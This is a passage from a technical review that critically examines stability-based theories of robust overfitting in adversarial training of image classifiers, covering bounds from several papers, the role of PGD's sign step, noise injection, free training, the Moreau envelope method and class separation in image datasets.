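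The faster decline in robust accuracy at larger ε is the better match to the bound, and no earlier stability bound for adversarial training had a term that grows with ε. But almost any theory would predict this faster decline, since a larger radius makes the task harder. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding ε fixed and varying L_z. The match also fails over a broader range of radii, because the bound keeps growing while the measured drop in robust accuracy stops growing beyond about 8/255.

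### Where the explanation is weakest

The formula gets the effect of the learning rate backwards, as the √T bound did. T* is inversely proportional to α, so cutting the rate tenfold should delay overfitting tenfold, but in practice robust test error usually starts to rise soon after such a cut. On the CIFAR schedule of Rice and colleagues, the bound on the gap grows by only 5.5% after the first cut. Nearly all of its growth occurs during the first 100 epochs, when robust test error is mostly falling.

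The η term also has no factor of 1/n. In the worked example, ten times as much data moves T* from 998 steps to 1,000 and lowers the bound by 0.0004. The theory therefore doesn't explain why extra data, one of the few interventions that reliably work, largely removes the rise in real networks.

The assumptions also exclude the networks in the experiments. The gradient of a ReLU unit with respect to its weights w is x when w·x is positive and zero when it is negative. A tiny change in x can therefore change the gradient by the full length of x, about 28 for a CIFAR image. No finite L_z bounds this jump, so η = 2L_zε is infinite for any positive radius. Xiao and colleagues again appeal to the near-smoothness of very wide networks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, also assumes smoothness. It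 concedes that ReLU does not strictly satisfy its assumptions, but claims that its analysis extends to non-smooth activations. Zhang, Wang and Arora's *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) instead analyses actual two-layer networks without assumptions about the data, but it too requires a smooth activation.

Even for smooth networks, calculating the bound requires L_z, which Xiao and colleagues do not measure. To give a sense of scale, a linear classifier with logistic loss on CIFAR images at ε = 8/255 has an L of about 29 and an η of at least 1.7. With D = 1 and α = 0.001, T* is at most about 140 steps, less than 0.3% of the first pass through the data. A larger D would increase T* proportionally, but the actual decline begins around the hundredth pass. Part of the problem is that L_z has to hold for every possible weight vector, including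 many that training never reaches. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a local L_z(θ) instead, and lowering it with a penalty term or a smoother activation function such as SiLU.

### Bounds that depend on the data

Because uniform stability is a worst-case condition, its bounds are the same for easy and hard data. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, instead use on-average stability, which averages over training sets, replacement examples and test points drawn from the data distribution.

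Two new quantities then appear. The spread σ measures how far the gradient on one example typically lies from the average gradient, and r is the amount by which the initial adversarial test loss exceeds the best possible. For a convex loss and a constant step size, the bound for a single pass through the data is

$$\eta\alpha LT+\frac{2\alpha LT}{n}\left((1+\sqrt2)\,\sigma+2\sqrt{\eta L}\right)+\frac{4L\sqrt{\alpha rT}}{n} .$$

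Everything that depends on the data is multiplied by 1/n, and the term ηαLT is unchanged. In the worked example at 1,000 steps, ηαLT is 0.1, while the part that Wang and colleagues refine was only 0.0004 before their refinement. Their version therefore changes the bound little for adversarial training at a realistic radius. It helps most when η is zero and σ is small, because the bound then grows like √T/n and a good starting point lowers it.

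The analysis is also restricted to a single pass over the training data, while robust overfitting takes about a hundred passes to appear. Wang and colleagues give a result for repeated passes, with step sizes that shrink like 1/t, but it depends on the data only through the final adversarial test loss. Their non-convex result also assumes that the second derivatives of the ordinary loss change smoothly with the weights and the input. This assumption lets the growth with T depend on the curvature of the loss at the initial weights as well as on its worst-case smoothness. They leave the case of ReLU networks open.

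Their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet cover radii from 0 to 8/255. The robust generalization gap grew with the radius and was already large at 2/255. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gap widened throughout training, but robust test accuracy rose for the first 100 epochs and fell only after the learning rate dropped. A growing gap is therefore not enough to explain robust overfitting.

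To test whether the data matter, they also altered both the training and the test images of CIFAR-10 with poisoning attacks, which add small patterns that a network learns easily. With training at ε = 4/255, several of these attacks shrank the robust generalization gap, which is consistent with the data-dependent bound but cannot be explained by a uniform one. This supports including the distribution in the theory but does not test the η term, which is the same in both bounds.

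### Later uses and objections

Approximate smoothness has become a standard tool for comparing training methods. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 models on seven datasets, uses it to compare adversarial training with methods that train on random perturbations and aim for correct answers on most of them. In its experiments, the random-perturbation methods had smaller generalization errors, and adversarial training was more robust to worst-case attacks. But its η is a multiple of ε plus a constant that does not depend on ε. At ε = 0 the bound therefore still contains a term that grows with T and does not shrink with n, so it loses the original bound's main attraction, which was that it reduced to the bound for ordinary training.

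*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends the convex analysis to a group of machines that train together, each repeatedly averaging its weights with its neighbours' (the "diffusion" of the title). The bound again grows with ε and with the sum of the step sizes. The experiments use logistic regression, so they provide little evidence about deep networks.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, object that neither the bound of Xiao and colleagues nor that of Wang and colleagues vanishes as the sample grows. The lemma uses only the fact that z₁ and z₂ both lie within ε of z, so it allows the attack to move by 2ε after an arbitrarily small change in the weights. How far a real attack moves depends on how it computes the perturbation, which the η-based proofs ignore. Tian and Mao trace the problem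 to the sign function in PGD.

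## How the attack's sign step can cause overfitting

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so if a tiny change in the weights turns a gradient from slightly positive to slightly negative, the pixel moves a full step in the opposite direction. Tian and Mao argue that these reversals make adversarial training unstable. They attribute the instability to the algorithm that approximates the maximum in the loss, whereas in earlier stability theories it came from the maximum itself.

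### Two attacks and a measure of their movement

Their framework separates the attack used in training from the attack used in evaluation. Let π(x; θ) be the perturbed image used for training at weights θ, and J(x; θ) the perturbed image used for evaluation. If J leaves the image unchanged, the generalization gap is the ordinary clean one. The bounds of Xiao and colleagues take both π and J to be the exact worst case, but networks also overfit when trained with real attacks, which only approximate it. Tian and Mao trained a network against PGD with only three steps of 7/255 inside a radius of 8/255, and its test error against that same weak attack rose after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100.

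They measure an attack's sensitivity to the weights by its c-expansiveness,

$$q_c(\pi)=\sup_{x}\;\sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c}\frac{\|\pi(x;\theta)-\pi(x;\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|} .$$

This ratio is the farthest the perturbed image can move per unit change in the weights, counting only weight changes larger than c. Without that threshold, the ratio would be infinite for the sign attack, because an arbitrarily small weight change can reverse a pixel's perturbation. Two perturbed versions of an image are never more than 2ε√d apart, so with the threshold the ratio is at most 2ε√d/c.

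In the one-weight linear classifier, the worst-case perturbation moves by 2ε when the weight changes sign, so q_c = 2ε/c. At ε = 8/255, q_c is 0.63 for c = 0.1 and 627 for c = 0.0001.

For PGD with some function G in place of the sign, Tian and Mao prove a second limit. Suppose G changes by at most a times the change in its input. Suppose also that the loss gradient with respect to the image changes by at most M times a change in the weights and H times a change in the image. Then K steps of size s give

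$$q_c(\pi)\le\min\left(s\,a\,M\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1+s\,a\,H)^k,\;\frac{2\varepsilon\sqrt d}{c}\right).$$

The value of a is 1 for the raw gradient and γ for tanh(γu). For the sign function a is infinite, so only the second limit applies.

### A bound proportional to 1/n

The proof again follows two training runs whose datasets differ in one example. On a shared example, their gradients differ by up to β times the distance between the runs, as before, and the difference between the two perturbed images now adds up to L_z q_c(π) times that distance. If δ_t is the expected distance after t steps,

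$$\delta_{t+1}\le\big(1+\alpha\beta+\alpha L_z\,q_c(\pi)\big)\,\delta_t+\frac{2\alpha L}{n}.$$

In the recursion of Xiao and colleagues, a shared example adds αη to the distance even if the runs coincide. Here it only multiplies a distance that already exists, so the runs can separate only through the odd example, which they draw once in n steps. Tian and Mao then replace α with its largest permitted value, 1/β, and sum:

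$$\delta_T\le\frac{2L}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(2+\frac{q_c(\pi)L_z}{\beta}\right)^t .$$

The bound is proportional to 1/n. For convex losses the 2 becomes a 1, and without an attack the result matches the bound of Hardt and colleagues up to constants. If the loss is μ-strongly convex in the weights and q_c(π) is below μ/(2L_z), the bound does not grow with T.

However, for the recursion to hold at every step, the proof sets the threshold c to the smallest nonzero distance between the runs over all possible random draws. With random initial weights, the theorem does not keep this distance away from zero. The distance can also shrink as n grows, because a larger dataset allows more sequences of draws. For the sign attack, q_c may then grow without limit and cancel the 1/n. For a smooth attack, the first limit on q_c holds for any c, so the 1/n rate is much safer.

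### Where the constant 2ε√d comes from

Two runs with slightly different weights can also have different losses on a new image because the evaluation attack perturbs it differently for each. Let L_x be the most the loss can change per unit change in the image. For any threshold c* that one cares to choose,

$$\text{expected gap}\le\big(L+L_x\,q_{c^*}(J)\big)\,\delta_T+L_x\cdot2\varepsilon\sqrt d\cdot P(c^*),$$

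where P(c*) is the probability that the final distance between the runs is below c*. If the evaluation attack has bounded expansiveness even at c = 0, one can choose c* = 0. The last term then vanishes, and the gap shrinks like 1/n.

Sign-based PGD has no such bound, so Tian and Mao let c* shrink with n. They assume that the two runs never end more than a distance B apart and set c* = B/√n. The first term then shrinks like 1/√n, but the second approaches

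$$\left(1-\frac{\delta_T}{B}\right)L_x\cdot2\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 2ε√d is about 3.5, and the factor in brackets approaches 1 as the dataset grows. Even with unlimited data, the bound guarantees only that the gap is below about 3.5L_x.

In this formula, a more stable algorithm has a smaller δ_T and therefore a larger constant. Tian and Mao see this as an intrinsic tension, but it is an artefact of the proof. If δ_T is zero, the two runs end at the same weights, the evaluation attack produces the same image for both, and their losses are equal. Yet the formula gives its largest value in this case, because it uses the full 2ε√d for any distance below c*, including zero.

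When the evaluation attack finds the true worst case, the constant isn't needed. Like the clean loss, the adversarial loss changes by at most L per unit change in the weights. The worst perturbation may jump, but only between images with equal loss. Sign-based PGD finds the exact maximum for a linear classifier, so the gap there is at most Lδ_T, even though the perturbations still reverse. In a deep network, the jumps can add to the gap at most the amount by which PGD falls short of the maximum. Tian and Mao say that their constant does not prove that the gap persists. The argument still applies to training, where reversals in π can drive the weights apart.

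### The size of the bound

The bound grows exponentially with the number of training steps T, even without an attack, because each term in the sum is a power of a number that is at least 2. With L = β = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound exceeds 1 after 14 steps. One pass over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, and keeping the bound below 1 for that long would require more than 10¹¹⁸ training examples.

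Even with the actual step size in the recursion, the bound is about 600 billion after one pass when α = 0.1, β = 1 and there is no attack. The non-convex bound of Hardt and colleagues, which uses shrinking step sizes, does not grow this fast. For convex losses with L_z = 1, an expansiveness of only 0.01 pushes the bound above 1 within two passes.

So although this bound shrinks with more data, it is useless after a few dozen steps, and robust overfitting begins after tens of thousands. Tian and Mao concede that an upper bound may not be enough to explain poor generalization, and they rely on their experiments to connect the theory to robust overfitting.

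### Replacing the sign function

The experiments follow the setup of Rice and colleagues on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They use the usual ten-step attack at ε = 8/255, with a smaller step size of 1/255 on SVHN.

One set of experiments replaced the sign function with tanh(γu), with γ between 1 and 100,000. This function is almost the sign function at large γ and nearly proportional to the gradient at small γ. The generalization gap shrank as γ fell, whether measured with the training attack, sign-based PGD or clean images, and the trend was similar on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the test error against the training attack rose after epoch 100 at γ = 100,000, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but not at γ = 10. Training with the raw gradient (G(u) = u) kept the gap small throughout.

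The networks trained with the smoother attacks remained vulnerable to sign-based PGD, even on their own training images. The gap between their training and test robust error was small, but both error rates were high.

A second set of experiments treats the sign step as one member of a family. At each step, the attacker approximates the loss by a straight line and takes the best step whose p-norm is at most λ_p. The best direction is

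$$G_p(g)=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\,|g|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{q-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

computed pixel by pixel. At p = ∞ this is the sign function, and at p = 2 it is the gradient scaled to length 1. At p = 1 only the pixel with the largest gradient moves. The total perturbation still has to stay within ε per pixel. Tian and Mao chose λ_p so that the set of allowed steps has the same volume for every p.

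On CIFAR-10, larger p tended to give larger gaps, and nearly every p of 1.3 or more gave a gap above 30 percentage points. Test error rose during training for p = 2 and p = 6 but not for p = 1. The clean generalization gap also widened with p. Sign-based PGD was again the strongest attack in the family.

Tian and Mao explain the trend by proving that the constant a for G_p is at least 1/(r·d^(1/p)) on gradients whose entries all have size at least r. This lower bound grows by a factor of d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR images, between p = 1 and p = ∞. But the expansiveness bound multiplies a by the step size λ_p, which shrinks as p grows. The table applies their volume formula to CIFAR images, where s is the step size of the sign attack.

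| p | Step size λ_p | Lower limit on a | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,132 s | 1/(3,072 r) | 0.37 s/r |
| 1.3 | 198 s | 1/(482 r) | 0.41 s/r |
| 2 | 26.9 s | 1/(55.4 r) | 0.48 s/r |
| ∞ | s | 1/r | s/r |

The product rises less than threefold over the whole range. It rises by only about a tenth between p = 1, where the network generalized well, and p = 1.3, where the gap was already large. These values are lower bounds, so the true values may differ more, but the lemma doesn't account for the trend.

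The size of the perturbation is a better explanation. At p = 1, each step pushes a single pixel value to its limit, so ten steps from the clean image change at most ten of the 3,072 values. Two such perturbations are at most 2ε√10 ≈ 0.2 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with 3.5 for the sign attack. The p = 1 attack also jumps, because it switches pixels whenever two of them tie for the largest gradient, but its jumps are much smaller.

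### Smoother attacks or weaker ones?

The tanh and raw-gradient experiments also confound the attack's smoothness with its strength. In ten raw-gradient steps of 2/255, a pixel moves by at most 20/255 times its largest gradient along the way, so it can reach the limit of 8/255 only if that gradient is at least 0.4. A pixel whose gradient stays at 0.01 moves by 0.2/255, a fortieth of the limit. With tanh, the same pixel moves by about 2/255 at γ = 10 and by the full 8/255 at γ = 100,000.

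Lowering γ therefore acts much like lowering ε. Wei and colleagues found only slight robust overfitting at ε = 2/255, so one would expect a flatter test curve at γ = 10 even if expansiveness played no part. Weaker perturbations could also explain why clean test error fell as γ decreased, because training on them is closer to ordinary training, which has better clean accuracy. Tian and Mao suggest instead that the usual loss of clean accuracy may be a side effect of the sign function.

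A fairer comparison would match the attacks by strength, raising the step size of the tanh attack until it increases the training loss as much as sign-based PGD does. If the tanh attack still gave a smaller generalization gap, the sign function's reversals would be a cause of overfitting. On the present evidence, the smoother attacks seem mostly to train less robust networks.

Tian's doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2025), extends the theory to account for the number of attack steps, K. As K grows, the expansiveness limit for a smooth G rises, while Tian's bound on how far PGD falls short of the maximum loss shrinks. Fewer steps should therefore mean a smaller generalization gap but less robustness on the training images.

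The trade-off is plausible but weakly supported. The general shortfall bound levels off at a positive constant, and it assumes that the gradient is zero at the worst perturbation, which is never true for a linear classifier with nonzero weights. A second version of the bound shrinks to zero like 1/K, but it requires a loss that is concave in the image, which ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss do not have. For the sign attack itself, the bound on expansiveness is 2ε√d/c for every K, so the theory predicts no benefit from fewer steps. The three-step experiment is consistent with this, since that network also overfitted.

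### Perturbed data that become harder to learn

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, saved a network at several points during adversarial training. For each checkpoint, they attacked all the training and test images, trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images with no further attack, and tested it on the perturbed test images.

On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% with the epoch-80 checkpoint to 23.9% with the epoch-120 checkpoint, even though every image stays within ε of the original. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 49%. The increase coincided with the onset of robust overfitting. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which the adversarially trained network did not overfit, the new network's error stayed low throughout. Stronger weight decay during adversarial training lowered both the robust generalization gap and the new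 network's error.

The thesis repeats the study and reports errors of 4.13% for training on clean images, 6.06% for images attacked through a randomly initialized network, and 24.89% for the epoch-200 checkpoint. It gives two figures for epoch 80, 11.38% and 3.6%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Tian and Mao define the local dispersion of an attack by making two copies of an image, adding an independent small random change to each, attacking both, and taking the average squared distance between the results. Dispersion rose during adversarial training, while the perturbed images moved closer to the clean ones and the directions of the perturbations spread out. They conjecture that the decision boundary becomes more irregular as the network memorizes perturbed images, so the attack pushes nearby points in different directions.

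They also prove a bound on the generalization gap that grows with the square root of the expected dispersion and shrinks like 1/√n. In the 2023 version, the bound applies to a model fixed before the data are drawn. The thesis extends it to all models in a class, which a trained network requires, but the proof averages over random signs before it picks the worst model. The standard argument picks the worst model first, and reversing the order makes the bound too small. When the training points are far apart, the bound would fail for a class that contains a function that is high near every training point and low elsewhere. The link between dispersion and overfitting is therefore an observed correlation.

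The experiment is also flawed because Tian and Mao treat the perturbed training and test images as samples from one distribution, although the attacked network had already trained on the training images. Late in training, the network resists the attack on most of those images but fails on many test images, so the two sets carry different kinds of perturbation. A new network trained on the perturbed training images may do badly on the perturbed test images for that reason alone, and its error would rise just when the robust gap opens. Attacking two sets of images that were not used in the adversarial training would show whether the perturbed data become harder to learn. Even if they do, the thesis does not explain why dispersion grows.

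## Smoother training methods as tests of the stability theory

If kinks in the adversarial loss cause robust overfitting, a training method that avoids or removes them should shrink the robust generalization gap and stop the late rise in robust test error. The methods built on this reasoning also regularize the weights, weaken the attack or slow the fit to the training data, and any of these effects could shrink the gap on its own.

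### Adding noise to step off the kinks

Xing and colleagues proposed noise injection alongside their lower bound. At each step, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the weights and the image, attacks the noisy image at the noisy weights, and computes the gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights and pulls them back into a ball of fixed radius if they leave it.

When two runs of the one-weight classifier have weights on opposite sides of the kink at w = 0, adding the same noise to both weights nearly always puts them on the same side. If the weights are 0.0001 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, they end up on opposite sides in at most about 0.4% of steps.

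Let P be the probability that the noise fails to move a step away from the kinks, and Δ the error of the attack. For a constant step size α, below a limit that depends on how smooth the noise makes the loss, the expected distance between the runs is of order

$$\left(\sqrt P+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\alpha\sqrt T+\left(\Delta+\frac1n+P\right)\alpha T .$$

The α√T term now has a factor that goes to zero as the dataset grows, provided P does too. But P also multiplies αT, so it has to be very small. In the running example of 500,000 steps at α = 0.001, a P of 0.001 makes the αT term 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the original α√T term (ignoring constants). More noise lowers P but also raises the lowest training loss the algorithm can reach. The theorem covers linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, all with Gaussian inputs. Xing and colleagues prove a similar result for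 two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training.

The simulation measures how much the gradient changes between successive steps, divided by the distance the weights moved. Noise mostly reduced the extreme values of this ratio. It lowered the 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234 in one setting and 248 in another, but the mean only from 179 to 168 and 175, respectively.

The simulation is unusual, though, because its best robust model has zero weights and predicts zero for every input. It uses ten-dimensional linear regression with ε = 2, true weights of length 1 and label noise of variance 4. Near θ = 0, the attack raises the expected loss by at least 7.1‖θ‖, while a better fit lowers it by at most 2‖θ‖. Training starts at this optimum, which is also a kink in the loss, so the simulation is useful for studying kinks but is a poor model of a network that has learned something.

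Xing and colleagues report that noise narrowed the gap between training and test performance of deep networks on CIFAR-10. This does not establish the cause, because noise also regularizes where the loss has no kinks. Averaging a smooth loss over weight noise of variance ξ² adds roughly ξ²/2 times the sum of its second derivatives, which penalizes sharply curved solutions. A narrower gap can also come from a worse fit to the training data, so it does not show whether peak robust accuracy improved.

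### Updating the weights and the attack together

Xing and colleagues also found that more accurate attacks gave better results on CIFAR-10, as their bound suggests. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, argue for solving the inner maximization less completely. They study "free" adversarial training, which other researchers introduced to save computing time.

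Free training draws a batch of images, gives each a random perturbation r, and reuses the batch several times in a row. Each time, a single backward pass through the network produces both gradients, one for the weights and one for the perturbation:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,g_\theta,\qquad r\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(r+s\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_r)\big).$$

Ten-step PGD training needs eleven backward passes for each weight update, where free training needs one.

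Cheng and colleagues prove stability bounds for losses that are neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation. These bounds suggest that free training can have a smaller generalization gap than training with a fully solved attack. They also prove a comparable bound for "fast" training, which takes one gradient step per attack. In their experiments on standard image datasets, free training had a considerably smaller gap over a similar number of iterations. A free version of TRADES likewise had a smaller gap than the original.

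The smaller gap under free training is weak evidence about kinks. Free training doesn't change the adversarial loss, and under the per-pixel attack it keeps the sign function that Tian and Mao blame for overfitting. It also trains on weaker perturbations, since r starts at random for every batch and takes only one step before the weights change. As with the tanh attacks, the gap may be smaller simply because the training problem is easier.

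The bound for fast training shows why the gap alone is a poor measure of success. One-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, where the network fails on both training and test images, so the gap is close to zero.

### The Moreau envelope

A more direct approach replaces the adversarial loss with a smooth function that has the same minimizers. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Moreau envelope, a standard tool for non-smooth optimization.

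The method needs the loss to be weakly convex. A function h is l-weakly convex if adding l‖θ‖²/2 makes it convex, so h can curve downward at a rate of at most l. When the ordinary loss is β-smooth, adding β‖θ‖²/2 makes it convex for every fixed perturbation. Taking the maximum over perturbations preserves convexity, so the adversarial loss is weakly convex with l = β. Any kinks in the adversarial loss therefore point downward, like the kink of |w| at zero.

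Let R_S(w) be the average adversarial loss on the training set S. The method keeps a second set of weights u and defines

$$M(u)=\min_w\Big[R_S(w)+\frac p2\|w-u\|^2\Big].$$

If p is larger than l, the penalty outweighs any downward curvature, and the expression in brackets is strongly convex in w. The inner problem is to find its minimizer w(u), and the outer problem is to minimize M over u.

Strong convexity makes the inner problem stable even without smoothness. Replacing one training example changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n. The objective is (p − l)-strongly convex, so its minimizer moves by at most 2L/(n(p − l)).

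The outer problem is smooth because the gradient of M is p(u − w(u)), and w(u) changes gradually with u. In the one-weight classifier, the kink comes from the term (ε/2)|w|. The envelope of this term is the parabola pu²/2 for u within ε/(2p) of zero, so its slope changes continuously instead of jumping at zero. At p = 1 and ε = 8/255, the parabola covers u from −0.016 to 0.016.

In practice, the algorithm runs ordinary adversarial training on the penalized loss for N steps, starting from the current w, and then takes one gradient step on u:

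$$u\leftarrow u-\alpha p\,(u-w)=\tau u+(1-\tau)w,\qquad \tau=1-\alpha p .$$

So the outer step is a form of weight averaging.

For convex losses, let e be the largest distance between the w that the inner steps reach and the true minimizer. The bound is

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;L\left(\frac{2L}{n}+2pe\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t .$$

This bound has the same form as the approximate-smoothness bound of 2022, with 2pe in place of η. If e is of order 1/(pn), the whole bound shrinks like 1/n. For weakly convex losses and shrinking step sizes, the bound is of order L²T^q/(n·min{l, p − l}) for some q below 1.

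The drawback is that the inner problem must be solved very accurately. After N single-example steps, the bound on e is (L + pD)/((p − l)√N), where D is the diameter of the allowed set of weights. With one pass over 50,000 images, the bound on 2pe is therefore at least about 0.009L, over 200 times the term 2L/n. It is also about the size of the η = 0.01 in the earlier example, which the method was supposed to remove. Making 2pe as small as 2L/n takes about n² inner steps, or 50,000 passes over the data. Xiao and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training needs just as many for its own guarantee, but their experiments use far fewer.

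ReLU networks also fall outside the theorem. Their ordinary loss can have concave kinks, like the one in −|w| at zero, and adding a quadratic term cannot make such a function convex. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the gap between weak convexity and real deep networks.

### Wide shallow networks

For two-layer networks with smooth activations, *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* derives the weak-convexity constant from the network itself. The network has m hidden units and fixed output weights of size 1/√m, and training minimizes the logistic loss. Let H bound how fast the activation's slope changes, and let C be the largest length of a perturbed input. Because each unit contributes curvature of order H/√m, the adversarial loss is weakly convex with

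$$l=\frac{HC^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

As the width m grows, the loss becomes almost convex for any data and any set of allowed perturbations. If m is at least H²C⁴α²(T+1)² and the attack finds the exact maximum, the distance between the final weights of two runs of full-batch gradient descent is at most of order C(α√T + αT/n). The √T term therefore carries over from convex losses to a simple class of networks. Gradient descent on the Moreau envelope removes the √T term and leaves CαT/n, but it requires solving a min-max problem at every step.

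Zhang, Wang and Arora interpret the width condition as a form of early stopping, since it limits the number of training steps T to roughly √m/(HC²α). For CIFAR images with C = 28, H = 1, m = 10,000 hidden units and α = 0.001, the limit is about 130 steps. The proof doesn't apply to longer training, but the theorem doesn't imply that test error rises after that point.

Their guarantees on robust test loss apply only to the best iterate, so they cannot describe a later decline in robustness. They also give no reason to expect the envelope to improve the best iterate, because the bound has the same form for both methods. For T up to order n², the best robust loss is at most 1.1 times that of any comparison network, plus a term of order 1/√T. The envelope improves the stability bound, but its approximation error and its limit on the step size cancel that improvement.

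*Towards Understanding Generalization of Federated Adversarial Learning* (2026) extends the envelope to federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data. Its bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent grows with the attack strength ε, but its bound with the envelope does not. An experiment could test this directly by checking whether the gap under the envelope method stays about the same as ε increases.

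### Does peak accuracy improve?

Xiao and colleagues tested their envelope method on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255. With ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy showed its usual decline from about epoch 100. It no longer declined with the envelope method, although the network still fitted the perturbed training images well.

They show the best and final values only as curves, but they tabulate robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is stronger than PGD. The network is a Wide ResNet-28-10, and the baseline figures come from an earlier study.

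| Training loss and data | Ordinary training (%) | Envelope method (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial loss, extra unlabelled images | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.32 |
| TRADES, extra unlabelled images | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.31 |

The baselines are probably not overfitted networks. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the same architecture finished training with 48.6% robust accuracy under PGD, so a fully overfitted network should score lower under AutoAttack. If the baselines are close to the best that ordinary training can do, the method raises peak robust accuracy by a little under one point for plain adversarial training and by about three for TRADES. Its main benefit for plain adversarial training would then be removing the need to choose when to stop training.

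Xiao and colleagues note that the envelope method gains nearly the same amount with and without extra images. They take this as evidence that the generalization gap has two separate parts, one caused by kinks, which the method removes, and another that more data reduces. But extra images already remove most of the late rise in robust test error. If the envelope method worked by preventing that rise, it should help much less when extra images are used. The steady gain of 3.3 points looks more like a general improvement.

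The remaining gap is also hard for the theory to explain. The envelope bound has the same T^q/n form as the bound for ordinary training, in which networks generalize well. Yet the network fits its perturbed training images and fails on almost half of the test images under attack.

### Smoothing or averaging?

One comparison in the paper's appendix nearly separates the effect of smoothness from that of weight averaging. Setting p = 0 removes the penalty and its smoothing but keeps the averaging. On CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss, this version reached 63.17% robust accuracy. Across eleven positive values of p, from 0.00001 to 100,000, accuracy ranged from 62.40% to 63.86% with no trend. The theorem requires p to exceed l, which the smallest of these values are unlikely to do in a deep network.

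The averaging rate τ mattered much more. Robust accuracy was 56.86% at τ = 0, 58.34% at 0.5, 62.57% at 0.9 and 63.17% at 0.995. Xiao and colleagues describe τ = 0 as the proximal point method, which keeps the envelope but does no averaging, and say that it performed like ordinary training and did not prevent robust overfitting. On that reading, the improvement comes from averaging rather than smoothing.

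The second half of that conclusion is firmer than the first. The same 63.17% appears in both sweeps, so the runs that varied τ may have used p = 0. In that case, τ = 0 is ordinary training, and nobody has tested smoothing without averaging. The runs at large p are also puzzling, because training should have diverged unless the code handles the penalty differently from the published algorithm. A gradient step on the penalty multiplies w − u by 1 − αp, which is about −10,000 for a learning rate α of 0.1 and p = 100,000.

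Plain averaging has no uniform-stability guarantee for non-smooth losses, as Xiao and colleagues note. It still works as well as the method that has the guarantee, which is evidence against their explanation for the gain. Averaging also slows the change in the returned network. With their default τ = (t − 1)/t and one outer step per epoch, u is the plain mean of the weights from all epochs so far. At epoch 200, half of that mean comes from the first 100 epochs, before the learning rate drops and robust accuracy starts to fall. The method therefore works partly like early stopping.

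A cleaner test would solve the penalized problem accurately, with p above l, and evaluate w instead of the average u. It would compare that network with an ordinary one at the same robust training error, so that a slower fit could not explain the difference. Noise injection needs the same control, and also a comparison with training under the same noise but without an attack. If noise narrows the gap just as much in that case, the kinks that the attack creates are not the reason it helps.

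## How large a network must be to classify robustly

The stability theories take the network's size as given and study how training changes its weights. Another explanation is that practical networks have enough weights to classify their training images correctly under attack, but too few to represent a rule that also does so for new images. The argument begins with evidence that such a rule exists.

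### How far apart image classes lie

If two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where no classifier can label both correctly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in four image datasets. For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, measured as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

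| Dataset | 2ε | Training image to training image | Test image to training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes) | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The smallest distance exceeds 2ε in every dataset. SVHN comes closest to 2ε, and its figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also contains a few duplicates and noisy images.

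These measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that images from different classes may be closer together outside the datasets, but argue that such close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

### A robust rule built from distances

Let A and B be the sets of all possible images of two classes, at least 2ρ apart, and let dist(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest member of A. Yang and colleagues define

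$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{2\rho}$$

and classify by its sign. An image in A has dist(x, A) = 0 and dist(x, B) ≥ 2ρ, so f is at least 1. Moving the image by ε changes each distance by at most ε, and therefore changes f by at most ε/ρ. The sign stays correct for any ε below ρ. On CIFAR-10, ρ is 0.106 and ε is 0.031, so f stays above 0.7 on every image in A whatever the attacker does.

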